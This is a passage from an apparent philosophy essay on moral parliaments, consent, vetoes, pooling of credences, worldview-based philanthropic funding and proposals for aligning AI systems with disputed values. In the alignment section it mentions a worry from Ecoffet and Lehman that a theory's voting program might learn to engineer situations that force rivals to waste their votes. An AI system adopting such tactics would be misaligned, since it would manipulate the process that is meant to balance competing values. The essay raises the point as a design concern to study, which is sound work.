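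Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008), in *Discursive Representation*, propose an assembly between the two parliaments. Its members would represent discourses, which are shared ways of understanding an issue, including assumptions about who can act and why. Voters couldn't elect the members, because elected members would represent groups of individuals. Researchers would ask people to rank 35 to 60 statements about the issue, use statistics to reduce the rankings to a few discourses, and select people who fit each one closely. In a study of Russia in the late 1990s, the closest match for a discourse called "chastened democracy" was a public relations manager, who scored 70 out of 100.

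Dryzek and Niemeyer don't think the seats need to be proportional to anything. They want every relevant criticism of a policy to have a voice, even one that nobody believes, like the arguments of the devil's advocate who used to oppose candidates for sainthood. They also say that discourses need no moral standing of their own, because the point of representing them is to improve decisions and do justice to people, most of whom hold more than one discourse. This is a good case for letting the assembly criticise policies. But if it could also bind people, those people could ask who had authorised it, and Dryzek and Niemeyer recognise the risk of giving power to an unaccountable elite of social scientists.

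A person can represent others without knowing it. The philosopher Wendy Salkin, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, argues that someone becomes an informal representative when an audience treats her as speaking for a group, but that this isn't authorisation. If officials consulted a simulated delegate for livestock farmers, and the farmers had never heard of it, it would also be representing them without authorisation. Even if its predictions were perfect, the farmers would have given it no power to make concessions for them.

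### Signatures, silence and imagined agreement

If the thirty chose their delegates, they authorised them to bargain, but they may not have agreed to follow whatever the parliament decides. The philosopher A. John Simmons draws a similar distinction between making a promise, which is mainly to take on an obligation, and giving consent, which is mainly to authorise what someone else does (summarised in *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*).

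Actual consent is the clearest basis for a procedure. If all hundred owners agree to draw a ballot and a ballot for B comes up, the seventy lose, but they can't object that they weren't asked. Simmons (1998), in *Consent*, holds, however, that consent binds only if it is voluntary, which excludes coercion, exploitation and unfair bargaining advantages. What the person agrees to must also be acceptable. Most legal systems, for example, won't enforce an agreement to become a slave.

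Few members of any large society have expressly consented to its government, but John Locke argued that people who merely travel on a country's roads consent tacitly. Simmons accepts that silence can be consent. In an example that T. R. Edward discusses, the chairman of a company announces that next week's board meeting will be on Tuesday and asks for objections, and the members agree by staying silent. Simmons thinks their silence counts only because they know it will be taken as agreement, have time to object, and can do so easily and without suffering much for it. If the chairman had told them to object by cutting off an arm, their silence would not be consent. Living in a country usually fails these conditions, because nobody asks residents whether they agree and emigrating can cause them to lose their jobs and friends. Staying in the fund also fails them if anyone who leaves loses half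 her share.

*Locke, Simmons, and Consent* (Davis 2017) defends Locke by treating tacit consent as a presumption that evidence can overturn. Davis thinks people give express consent mainly by seeking to vote. That would bind the thirty once they took part. But a person may vote against a proposal only to stop others from imposing it on her, and that should overturn the presumption that she consents.

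Other philosophers appeal to what people would agree to if they were rational or impartial. Ronald Dworkin objected in the 1970s that an imagined contract isn't a contract at all, even a weak one. Suppose I would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday, when I didn't know its value. If I learn on Tuesday that it is a masterpiece, you can't make me sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Simmons similarly objects that a business isn't entitled to bill people who haven't signed up, even if it serves its customers so well that any sensible person would. Jean Hampton suggests that appealing to hypothetical consent leads back to Plato's view that especially wise and virtuous people should rule.

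A moral theory can't give or withhold consent, so Kira need only work out correctly that a compromise is the best deal her delegates for human welfare could get. Her neighbour can refuse a deal, and correctly predicting that the neighbour would accept is not the same as asking. A simulated parliament can therefore show people which agreement they might want to sign, but somebody still has to give them the chance to refuse.

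Simmons (2005) holds in *Consent Theory for Libertarians* that political obligation and legitimate government depend on actual consent. Most people have never consented, so one could conclude that most citizens have no obligation to obey even a just state. Simmons (2019) notes in *Obligation, political* that anarchists and other sceptics accept this conclusion, while many theorists look for other grounds for obligation. A hundred people who share a fund could all sign their consent to a parliament, but a country's parliament needs some other source of authority if it is to have any.

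### Laws that everyone could accept

John Rawls and his followers replace consent with public justification. As *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2024) states the principle, governments may not enforce a law unless they can justify it to every reasonable person. Rawls required this only for basic justice and the essentials of a constitution. A law can meet this test without being anyone's first choice, and how many laws meet it depends on how strict the standard of justification is.

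Suppose a group accepts any option for the fund that is worth at least 0.5 on its scale. Then only C is acceptable to both groups. If the threshold is 0.9, no option is acceptable to both, and the money stays in the bank. Barrett and Schmidt favour a low threshold because it leaves room for compromises like C. They point out that someone who divided her credence equally between two views would probably choose the same compromise as a hedge.

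They ask whether moral uncertainty can justify the principle itself. If a reasonable person rejects a law, she might be right. Enforcing a law that people reasonably reject may also be disrespectful. Many theories include a presumption against coercion, whereas no plausible theory holds that failing to coerce people is wrong in itself. So a government that is unsure about morality has several reasons not to enforce such a law.

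But doing nothing can also be a disaster. Barrett and Schmidt give the example of a meat tax that would greatly reduce animal suffering, but that some reasonable people reject because they think animals have no moral status. Suppose a government has 40% credence that animals matter. The tax is worth 100 if they do and −2 if they don't, and overriding the objectors subtracts 10 in either case. Under MEC, which Barrett and Schmidt assume, the tax is worth 40 − 1.2 − 10 = 28.8, so the government should impose it. If the benefit to animals were 20 instead of 100, the total would be −3.2, and the government should respect the objection.

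Barrett and Schmidt conclude that public justification is a weighty principle that high stakes can override, and that it weighs more when more people object or when their objections are stronger. This protects the thirty less than it seems to, because it depends partly on the chance that they are right. An onlooker who found a conclusive argument against Q would have less reason to listen to them. The remaining reason would be the possibility that overriding people is wrong even when they are mistaken. In effect, Barrett and Schmidt's government is hedging against the possibility that it owes people fairness.

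### Objections from individuals and equal votes

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) compares the objections of individuals. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. In his best-known example, Jones, a technician, is receiving painful electric shocks in a television station, and rescuing him would interrupt a football match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks one should rescue Jones however many people are watching, because no single viewer has an objection as strong as Jones's.

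Scanlon's test helps the ten people who lost all fifty votes to the other ninety. Letting the ten decide five of the questions would lower the total number of times people get their way. But each of the ten would win nothing under majority rule, and so has a stronger objection to it than each of the ninety has to winning only forty-five times. The test is less helpful to the thirty supporters of Q, who object on behalf of hens rather than themselves. Scanlon considers letting trustees raise objections for animals, but this brings back the problem of appointing proxies.

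Thomas Christiano gives a more direct defence of voting in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). People disagree about justice, and each is likely to favour her own interests without noticing. An equal vote treats them as equals in a way they can all see, and someone who defies the result puts her own judgement above everyone else's. On this account, a decision can bind the thirty even if they never accepted the procedure and couldn't accept the result on its merits. But Christiano thinks a democracy has less authority over a minority that always loses, so his argument doesn't settle the matter against the ten.

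None of these arguments gives a theory any authority over the agent, because a theory has no claims of its own.

### Who has to know how the votes are counted

Newberry and Ord's delegates expect a lottery, but the option with the most votes wins. In a parliament of people, this would undermine actual consent, because people who agreed to a lottery haven't agreed to plurality rule. Public justification seems more permissive, since a government could perhaps justify a secret rule if asked, but Rawls requires that citizens know the principles that govern them. Christiano also requires equality to be visible, and Scanlon asks what informed people could accept.

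However, people can knowingly accept some ignorance. Patients in a drug trial agree not to be told whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. The owners of the fund could agree to let software delegates bargain in the false belief that a lottery will decide. The owners would know how the votes were counted, so nobody would deceive them, and the thirty could refuse if they thought the arrangement gave them too little protection.

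But the procedure can be public only if the owners give up control over their delegates during the bargaining. If the seventy could give new instructions, they would tell their delegates to stop making concessions, because seventy votes are enough to win. The owners could still read the record afterwards and demand an explanation, which is a form of accountability, but it would be too late to change the vote.

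### Twenty votes or one veto

Suppose a hospital could save five patients by testing a drug on Ana, who has refused. The director has 80% credence in a theory that requires her to save as many lives as possible, and 20% in one that forbids using anyone without their consent.

In the director's moral parliament, the prohibition gets twenty votes, as the absolute ban on pork does in Kira's. The delegates may trade these votes. Suppose the hospital also tests drugs on ten unconscious patients a year without their permission, and the other eighty delegates see little value in these tests. The twenty delegates for the prohibition could offer to support the test on Ana if the eighty agree to end the practice. The eighty have a reason to accept, because the delegates expect a lottery, and the deal removes a 20% chance that Ana is spared the test.

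It isn't clear that delegates for a theory of rights should accept the deal, even though it means one violation instead of ten. Robert Nozick argued that rights are constraints on what anyone may do, rather than goals to promote, so nobody may violate Ana's right even to prevent ten similar violations by others. A delegate who bargains to minimise violations has replaced this theory with a different one, so a faithful delegate would refuse to bargain and would probably lose.

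The director could avoid this by giving the theory a veto. But if every absolute prohibition came with a veto, a theory that forbids killing insects could restrict much of her life even if she thought it very unlikely to be true. Without vetoes, she may violate someone's rights if the theory of rights is true. She can't avoid both risks by redesigning the parliament.

Suppose a hundred patients vote on the test, and eighty are in favour. If Ana has a right not to be used, her refusal settles the matter whatever the others think, because the veto belongs to the person whose body the hospital would use. Her veto doesn't depend on her own moral theory either, so she can refuse even if she is one of the eighty who think people in her position ought to volunteer. If she changes her mind and agrees, the twenty opponents can't veto the test on her behalf, even if they believe in the right.

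This supports an argument for keeping rights outside a parliament of people. Delegates have only the powers that their constituents can give them, and none of the eighty has the authority to use Ana, so they can't give it to their delegates. Ana might have given the delegates that authority by agreeing to the procedure, but a general agreement to accept majority votes doesn't clearly cover experiments on her body. If her right not to be used this way is inalienable, which is one explanation Simmons mentions for the limits on consent, even agreeing specifically to the experiments wouldn't give them that authority.

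People disagree about which rights exist. Some of the fund's owners may say that hens have a right not to live in cages, while farmers say they have a right to use their property as they like. If every claimed right came with a veto, the parliament could neither ban cages nor permit them. Jeremy Waldron argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that moving such questions from a legislature to a court doesn't avoid a vote, because judges who disagree about rights also decide by majority, although there are fewer of them and nobody else can vote.

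Waldron shows that somebody has to decide which rights count. That doesn't mean the eighty should decide whether Ana has a right against them, when they want the benefits of the test. A constitution could protect the clearest rights in advance and leave disputed ones, such as the farmers', to ordinary votes. The founders would still have to decide which rights are clear, but at least they would do so before anyone knew that Ana was the patient.

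Moral uncertainty offers some support for fixed protections. Barrett and Schmidt point out that a government might think torture is justified in very rare cases and still do best by never torturing anyone, because it is much more likely to torture wrongly than to miss one of those cases. The director's eighty delegates could accept a ban on forced experiments for the same reason. But that ban would depend on a calculation about mistakes, and a large enough benefit would be a reason to abandon it. People who believe in Ana's right think it rules out this kind of calculation.

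### When everyone has a veto

If everyone could veto every decision, nobody could be outvoted. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked why people don't always insist on a veto, and distinguished two kinds of cost. External costs are the losses a person can expect when others make decisions against her will, and they fall to zero if nothing can happen without her agreement. Decision costs are the time and effort needed to reach agreement, and they rise as more people have to agree, especially near unanimity, when the last few can demand large concessions. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two.

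Suppose *N* of the hundred owners must agree. Let the decision costs be *N*²/100 and the external costs 100 − *N*. If a bad decision on a question would do twice as much harm, the external costs are 2(100 − *N*).

| People who must agree | Total cost, ordinary question | Total cost, more harmful question |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91 | 181 |
| 50 | 75 | 125 |
| 75 | 81 | 106 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

On these figures, the owners should settle ordinary questions by about half the votes, but more harmful ones by unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock similarly expected people to want larger majorities for decisions that could change basic rights. Requiring unanimity gives Ana a veto without first settling whether she has a right to one. But she would have it only if the harm were great enough, and ninety-nine others would have one too, so any of them could block the test after she had agreed to it.

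They also separated the choice of a rule from the decisions made under it. People who don't know which side they will be on in future disputes might unanimously adopt majority rule, even though they will later lose some votes. Everyone would then have agreed to the parliament's procedure without having to agree to each result. But the hundred owners already know who supports P, so the thirty have little reason to accept majority rule for this fund unless the seventy offer them something in return.

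The political scientist Douglas Rae objected in 1975 that requiring unanimity favours whatever is already happening. If a factory's smoke is making its neighbours ill, they need the owner's agreement to stop it, although he didn't need theirs to start. Public justification can have a similar bias, because if no proposed law passes its test, there is no law. The smoke then continues, even though the neighbours could also reasonably reject having no law.

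Vetoes would cause even more trouble among theories, since there may be no option that all of them permit. Newberry and Ord stipulate that each of Kira's three views about welfare permits only the option that produces the most welfare by its own count. Each view therefore permits a different dish, and if each could veto whatever it forbids, Kira couldn't order any of the three. She couldn't skip dinner either, because the humans-only view would forbid that.

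## When the people represented are themselves uncertain

So far, the seventy supporters of P and the thirty supporters of Q have been certain of their views, as delegates for theories always are. Plant points out that delegates who are certain have an odd attitude to studying ethics, because each will support it only if she expects it to win her theory more resources. He suggests adding some undecided delegates. A parliament that represents people already has undecided constituents, and its designers have to choose when to count the constituents' doubts.

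### Three ways to count the same doubts

Suppose each of the hundred owners of the fund has 0.6 credence in P and 0.4 in Q. Each owner could back the theory she thinks is more likely. The group could instead average its members' credences and use the averages to allot seats to the theories. Or each owner could work out for herself which option is best given her uncertainty, and vote for it.

| Method | Seats or votes | Result |
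|---|---|---|
| Each person backs her favourite theory | 100 seats for P | A |
| The group pools its credences | 60 seats for P, 40 for Q | A by simple majority, C if the delegates bargain |
| Each person hedges privately | 100 votes for C | C |

The entry for bargaining uses the weighted Nash formula with the random dictator point.

Backing favourites is simple, and it gives every delegate constituents who share a view and can hold her to it. But it ignores how confident they are in that view. If each person treats the two scales as equal, she scores A at 0.6 and C at 0.8, so all hundred prefer C even though their delegates unanimously choose A. Adding more people doesn't help, because the method leaves out the same 40% of each person's confidence.

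Pooling preserves the 40% credence in Q but not the information about who holds it. A hundred people who each have a credence of 0.6 in P have the same average as a group in which sixty are sure of P and forty are sure of Q. If the divided group chooses A, forty people lose to the other sixty, whereas nobody loses to anyone if the hundred uncertain people choose it. In the uncertain group, Q's forty delegates have no constituents of their own and hold seats only as a hedge, so pooling in effect turns a parliament of people into a parliament of theories.

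With private hedging, each person judges the stakes for herself and doesn't have to tell anyone her credences. She will choose C if she thinks a point on Q's scale is worth between about 0.4 and 6 points on P's. However, people can hedge only against their own uncertainty. If seventy people are sure of P and thirty are sure of Q, nobody has anything to hedge, and the two groups still have to bargain.

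The three methods can produce three different winners even without bargaining. Suppose 51 people have 0.55 credence in P and the other 49 have 0.05. If each person backs her favourite theory, P has 51 seats and the parliament chooses A. If the group pools its credences, the average credence in P is only 0.305, so Q has a large majority and the parliament chooses B. If each person hedges, the 51 vote for C, the 49 vote for B, and C wins.

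Private hedging can also penalise people for admitting their doubts. Suppose the seventy are sure of P, but the thirty have only 0.7 credence in Q. The thirty then value A at 0.3, B at 0.7 and C at 0.8, so they vote for C. If a random ballot decides, A has a 70% chance and C a 30% chance, and the seventy have no reason to concede more. The thirty value this lottery at 0.45. If they pretend to be certain of Q, the Nash formula gives C a 71% chance and A a 29% chance, which is worth about 0.66 by their actual credences.

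Pooling gives people a similar reason to exaggerate. One person who reports full confidence in P instead of 0.6 raises the average only to 0.604, but if everyone does it, P gets all hundred seats again.

If each member has a claim to influence, private hedging seems the best starting point, because people then vote for what they think best. Pooling makes more sense for a body that must act on a single set of beliefs, such as a charity's board.

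### Averaging credences

The simplest way to pool credences is linear pooling. The pooled credence in a theory is

w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

where cᵢ is person *i*'s credence in the theory and wᵢ is the weight the group gives her opinion. The weights add up to 1. They can be equal, as in the examples above, or larger for people with more expertise.

A standard objection is that the result depends on whether the group averages its credences before or after it learns something. Suppose two people have credences of 0.8 and 0.2 in P. They then hear that a philosopher they both respect has come to accept P, and both think this three times as likely if P is true as if Q is. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply her odds on P by three. Their credences rise to about 0.92 and 0.43, which average 0.68. If they had averaged first, to get 0.5, and then updated that figure in the same way, they would have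 reached 0.75. In a parliament of a hundred seats, P would get 68 seats if they averaged after hearing the news and 75 if they averaged before.

Geometric pooling avoids this. For each theory, the group raises each person's credence to the power of her weight and multiplies the results. It then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. In the example, this gives 0.75 in either order. But if even one person in a hundred has zero credence in Q, the product for Q is zero whatever the others think, and Q could lose all its delegates. That seems a worse fault in an assembly than sensitivity to timing.

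### Adherents as evidence

An average describes what people think, but it doesn't determine what an onlooker should think. Suppose the trustee, who finds P and Q equally likely, learns that seventy of a hundred people accept P and thirty accept Q. This may be evidence for P.

The French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for trusting the majority of a large group in 1785. His jury theorem assumes that one of two answers is correct, that each voter has the same chance of choosing it, and that voters err independently. If that chance is above one-half, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4), and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. If each voter is right only 49% of the time, a majority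 of 101 is right about 42% of the time, and larger groups do even worse.

On the same assumptions, the trustee can calculate the odds on P from the seventy-to-thirty split. If *p* is each person's chance of being right, the odds are (*p*/(1 − *p*))⁴⁰ to 1, because the margin is forty people.

| Each person's chance of being right | Odds on P |
|---|---|
| 49% | about 1 to 5 |
| 51% | about 5 to 1 |
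| 60% | about 11 million to 1 |

So the trustee would have to know people's competence very precisely, and in ethics she has no list of correct answers to test them against. She can't even assume their competence is above one-half. Large majorities have accepted slavery, and people who enjoy eating meat have a motive to believe it is harmless.

The assumption of independence matters just as much. Suppose each person is right 60% of the time, but the seventy took their view from seven teachers and the thirty took theirs from three. If the pupils repeat what they heard, the trustee has ten independent opinions rather than a hundred, and the odds on P are about 5 to 1 instead of 11 million to 1.

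The theorem also doesn't support allocating seats in proportion to the number of people on each side. Under its assumptions, the strength of the evidence depends only on the margin, so a split of 1,020 to 980 supports P as strongly as a split of 70 to 30. But proportional allocation would give P 51% of the seats in the first case and 70% in the second.

Philosophers have discussed a smaller version of the problem, in which the two people who disagree are epistemic peers, equally well informed about the question and equally good at thinking about it. In an example from David Christensen's "Epistemology of Disagreement" (2007), two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. They have been equally reliable in the past, so it seems each should become much less confident in her own figure. Adam Elga's "Reflection and Disagreement"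 (2007) defends a general version of this response, that a person should give a peer's judgement as much weight as her own. If the trustee had 0.7 credence in P and a peer had 0.3, she would move to about 0.5.

Thomas Kelly objected that this ignores how well each person reasoned. If the trustee assessed the arguments correctly and her peer made a mistake, the arguments still support her view, and she should stay closer to it. But she can't tell which of them made the mistake, and unlike the friends in the restaurant, they can't check with a calculator.

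Elga thought that people who disagree about a moral question such as abortion seldom consider each other peers. Each also thinks the other is wrong about many related questions, and so has some reason to consider her less reliable on this one. This seems a realistic account of most moral disputes, although it lets people dismiss their opponents very easily. The trustee should probably give most weight to people who thought the question through independently, especially those whose conclusions go against their own interests. After that, the opinions of another thousand people who have read the same books should hardly change her view.

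### Counting the same people twice

A parliament could have both kinds of delegate. Suppose the director of a foundation allocates 100 seats by her own credences and another 100 by the views of her 100 staff. Her credence in P starts at 0.5, and 70 of her staff support P. P therefore has 50 + 70 = 120 of the 200 seats. She then treats the staff's views as evidence and raises her credence in P to 0.83. P now has 83 + 70 = 153 seats, although none of the staff have changed their minds.

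This isn't always a mistake. If the staff have seats because they have a claim to a say, the same seventy people can affect the result for two separate reasons. Suppose the director discovers that all seventy learned P from one lecturer and that the thirty learned Q from another. The two groups now cancel out as evidence, so her credence in P returns to 0.5 and P loses thirty-three seats, but the staff keep their seats.

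But if the staff have seats only because their judgement helps to identify the true theory, the director has already used that judgement and should not count it again. If ten more people come to support P because she has become more confident in it, and she treats their support as further evidence, her confidence will rise again even though nobody has a new argument. She can prevent this loop by asking for people's views once, before they see anyone else's.

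### Dividing money between worldviews

A large funder can face similar uncertainty about which causes matter most. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes how the funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, now divides its money among four worldviews. One emphasises measurable gains in wellbeing, often among the world's poorest people. The others prioritise scientific and technological progress, the inclusion of animals, and preventing global catastrophes.

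Coefficient Giving generally allocates money according to how credible it finds each worldview, because it doubts that worldviews can be compared on a common scale. It accepts that this will not maximise its impact by any single standard. Kaczmarek and colleagues cite its main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, as people who apparently follow Proportionality. But the funder says it has no precise formula, and an earlier version of its policy, published in 2016, did not specify how much each worldview should get either.

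Besides the lack of a common scale, Coefficient Giving gives practical reasons for dividing the money. The best opportunities within each worldview run out, beliefs may change, and a range of causes attracts staff with different values, who can notice what the others miss. These reasons all concern how well the funder does its job, not whether a worldview's supporters have a claim to a share. But its main argument starts with people who disagree about values before turning to the funder's own uncertainty, so readers can easily take it as a case for treating those people fairly.

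The funder discussed fairness more openly in an earlier plan. In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2018) proposed dividing the money into "buckets" for different worldviews, partly because averaging across worldviews can give different answers depending on the unit of measurement. Suppose the funder has 50% credence that a chicken counts for 1% as much as a human and 50% that it counts for nothing. Measured in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 people. But if the funder measures everything in chicken lives, the human-centred view makes a person worth an astronomical number of chickens, and the same credences favour helping the people.

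Open Philanthropy described an even split as a first attempt at fairness between two imaginary agents with different goals, but thought it too blunt. It planned to consider how credible each worldview was and how much was at stake according to it, and to honour "fairness agreements", deals the agents would have made before knowing which causes would prove promising. For example, worldviews focused on the long term might get more money if the risk of extinction proved unexpectedly high. Since the deals were never actually made, nobody could complain if the funder ignored them. It would only lose a way of moving money to unusually good opportunities.

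The plan gave staff a smaller role than delegates have. They would enter their own figures in a spreadsheet, and the funder would take the medians. One person can't move a median far by exaggerating, so it is harder to manipulate than an average, but it can hide the views of a large minority. In the group of 51 and 49, for example, the median credence in P is 0.55 and the average is 0.305. The donors would then make the final decision, using the staff's figures as advice rather than counting them as votes. A member of staff whose favourite cause lost money could therefore object to the donors' judgement, but couldn't claim that they had ignored her vote.

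Open Philanthropy also treated people's support for a view as evidence for it. One reason it gave for putting more weight on the long-term future was that this view was disproportionately common among the people who seemed most knowledgeable about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. It acknowledged that it had also learned most of the arguments for the view from this movement. If those arguments had already persuaded Open Philanthropy, the fact that they had persuaded the people who made them was little further evidence.

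Even so, a funder can take on obligations to a worldview's supporters. The 2018 plan mentioned implicit commitments to grantees and proposed lowering budgets gradually over several years. If the funder lost all confidence in the animal-inclusive view, a pure parliament of theories would immediately cut that view's budget to zero. A charity that had hired staff expecting further grants could reasonably object, whatever the funder now believed about animals.

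Loans between worldviews raise the same problem. *Metanormative Methods*, a guide by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, suggests that one worldview might lend money to another whose projects are more urgent. Suppose the animal welfare team lends $10 million to the team working on catastrophic risks, and the funder loses confidence in the animal-inclusive view before repayment is due. The debt can lapse if the lender is only a theory, as in Lloyd's model, but cancelling it breaks a promise if the lender is a team that was promised the money. The guide likewise calls bargaining a more literal model for organisations and communities, whose members control some of the resources, than for individuals.

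### A fund for many donors

In 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which makes these steps explicit. The fund pools donations and divides them among other funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. Rethink Priorities' researchers define each worldview by features such as the value it places on different animals, the weight it gives to the distant future and its attitude to risk. They then assign a credence to each worldview. Rethink Priorities told a reader that there are fourteen worldviews.

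These are the organisation's credences, not its donors'. Donors can use an online quiz to see what their beliefs would imply, but only those who give more than $500,000 can submit a preferred allocation. The fund is therefore closer to a trustee people choose to rely on than to an assembly of donors.

Readers nonetheless raised questions about representation. One argued that half of the research team had been strong advocates for animal welfare and that none seemed to have a special interest in global health. Rethink Priorities' chief executive disputed this description of the team and asked critics to point to specific assumptions that were wrong. The reader's stated concern was bias. If that is a complaint about accuracy, the reply is a good one, because better figures would fix the problem. It would not satisfy someone who thought supporters of global health were entitled to a place on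 the team.

Another reader said the quiz left out his view. The lowest nonzero option values a shrimp's welfare at 0.1% of a human's, but he thinks the true figure could reasonably be far lower. Rethink Priorities replied that the quiz is a simplification and that its advanced mode allows other values. Missing views matter more in the fund's own model, because a worldview that isn't on the list gets no money, no matter how many people hold it.

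### Uncertainty about the rules

The designer of a parliament may also be unsure which rule is fair. In the fund example, she might have 0.6 credence that each of the hundred people has an equal claim to control the money, which gives the thirty supporters of Q 30% of it, and 0.4 credence that each has an equal claim to see it spent as they think right, which gives Q's supporters 50%. She could set up a second parliament whose delegates represent the two rules.

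The Cross-Cause Fund does something like this for methods of handling moral uncertainty. Its model calculates an allocation under each of nine methods, including Nash bargaining, and averages the results, weighted by the credence assigned to each method. Under the same approach, the thirty would get 38% (0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 50%).

However, the designer may also doubt that taking the average is the right method. She might prefer to follow her favourite rule, under which the thirty get 30%. She then needs a third parliament to choose between 30% and 38%, and a fourth to decide how the third should work. Plant leaves this problem open. He can stipulate that his delegates have no doubts about their theories, but the agent may still doubt that bargaining is the right way to combine them. Rethink Priorities had hoped that uncertainty about methods would be less severe than uncertainty about morality,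 but concludes that it doesn't appear to be.

Sometimes the regress does little harm. Suppose that at every level the designer has 0.6 credence in following her favourite answer and 0.4 in averaging. She first chooses between 30% and 50%, then between 30% and 38%, then 30% and about 33%, and then 30% and about 31%, so after a few levels it hardly matters where she stops. Philip Trammell showed in "Fixed-Point Solutions to the Regress Problem in Normative Uncertainty" (2021) that such hierarchies converge under fairly general conditions. But those conditions include a numerical scale for comparing the answers. The designer can't average a rule that gives every person a veto with a rule that gives the thirty 30% of the money.

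Convergence also addresses only how the designer should act on her own doubts. If she gives 38% to the thirty, the result is wrong under both of her rules, since one gives them less and the other gives them more. Whichever rule is right, somebody gets less than a fair share and needn't accept the designer's uncertainty as a reason for it.

The designer could instead let the hundred people choose the rule. They would need some procedure for choosing, so the regress could start again, but they don't have to resolve it before they act. They could begin with one vote each and keep the power to amend the procedure later. However, the seventy already know they are the majority, so they would probably vote for the rule that gives the thirty only 30%.

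## Delegates in proposals for aligning AI systems

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act according to human intentions and values. People disagree about values, so somebody has to decide which ones the system will follow and how much each will count. To make that decision, researchers have proposed using delegates for moral theories, delegates for people, or a mixture of the two.

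### Theories that vote on every action

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) built a working parliament of theories. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. Ecoffet and Lehman gave each theory its own score and had the theories vote on every action, with votes weighted by credence. They picture a theory's credence as its share of an imagined electorate, and suggest that the designer could set the credences from her own beliefs or from a survey of the people affected. With a survey, each theory's voting weight would depend on how many people support it, but the program would run the same way.

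They tested the program in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A trolley is about to hit some number of people, X, and the program can divert it onto a track where it will hit one person. Utilitarianism counts everyone who is harmed. The rival theory is deontological: it judges acts by rules, and counts only harm that the program itself causes.

Their first rule, Nash voting, gives each theory an equal budget of votes to cast for or against actions. A separate learning program casts each theory's votes, and the action with the highest credence-weighted total wins. The programs compete until they reach a Nash equilibrium, in which none could do better by changing only its own votes. This differs from the Nash bargaining solution, and the programs can't make contracts with each other.

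Nash voting turned out to be insensitive to stakes. When there was only one decision, each program spent its whole budget on its theory's favourite action, so the theory with more credence won however many people were on the track. It also missed compromises. In one test, the program had three options:

| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 |
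| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

If X is 10, diverting the trolley is nearly the best choice under both theories. Nash voting still chose one of the other two options, depending on which theory had more credence.

Both faults became less severe when the voting programs had less information. If a second trolley problem with an unknown number of victims was coming, the programs saved votes when little was at stake in the first. If they had trained against opponents whose values they couldn't predict, they sometimes settled on diverting the trolley. Newberry and Ord's delegates also compromise because they don't know the real voting rule.

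Ecoffet and Lehman also worry, though they didn't test this, that a theory's program might learn to create situations in which a rival has to use up its votes. Kira can stipulate that her imaginary delegates make no threats, but these delegates are real programs that adopt whatever tactics work, so their designer would have to find a way to prevent this tactic.

Their second rule, variance voting, rules out tactical voting. The program scores each action on each theory, rescales the scores so that every theory has the same variance, and adds them up, weighted by credence. It measures variance across all the situations it meets, so a theory has more influence when more than usual is at stake on that theory. Under this rule, the program's choices depended on the number of people on the track, and it often chose the compromise.

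But adding an option that both theories rank last can change the program's choice. Suppose five people are on the track and, for simplicity, the variance is calculated from this decision alone. The program diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. If we add a "doomsday" button that scores −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on the deontological theory, the program diverts the trolley only if that credence is above about 89%. The button raises the variance of the utilitarian scores so much that the difference between one victim and five almost disappears. The application for the rat experiment changed Abdullah's decision in a similar way. Ecoffet and Lehman note that a designer could delete this particular button, but they see no obvious way to extend that solution to more complex cases.

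### Theories weighted by a crowd

In *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023) set the weights using people's choices in the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. For the 51,122 respondents who had answered all thirteen dilemmas, they measured how often each person's choices fitted six principles. The three utilitarian principles were to save the most lives of any species, the most human lives, or the most years of human life. The three deontological principles were to spare pedestrians at the passengers' expense, not to swerve into anyone, and to protect people who cross legally. The averages determined each principle's share of a parliament with a hundred seats.

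Kuilman and colleagues then compared majority voting, "my favourite theory" and the Borda rule by counting how many of the six principles each decision respected or violated. With only two options, their Borda rule differs from majority voting mainly in letting delegates give both options a zero when their principle favours neither. The Borda rule appeared to do better on average, but they thought it would be misleading to discuss whether the advantage was significant.

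They doubt that the method transfers well from one person's uncertainty to a society's disagreements. The designers choose which theories to include, and they left out virtue ethics because it is hard to turn into a formula. People who judge situations as a whole may therefore have no delegate. A machine might also learn a principle incorrectly. For example, if its training data has no counterexamples, it could learn that anyone halfway across a crossing is crossing legally.

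The measure of success is also a poor guide to fairness between people. The problem of counting theories recurs here, because the three utilitarian principles often agree and a decision that satisfies them can score three points instead of the one it would score if there were a single utilitarian principle. The number of principles a decision respects also does not show how many of the 51,122 people would accept it. Their answers set the weights, but the delegates represent principles, and a respondent who always saves the most people may support several principles at once without being uncertain.

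### Fair principles for people who disagree

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that designers should look for principles that people who disagree about morality can regard as fair, rather than for the true moral theory. He argues that no theory now available is likely to contain the whole truth. Even if someone found one that did, she couldn't expect to convince everyone else by evidence and reasoning alone, so building a powerful AI system around it would impose her values on people who reasonably reject them.

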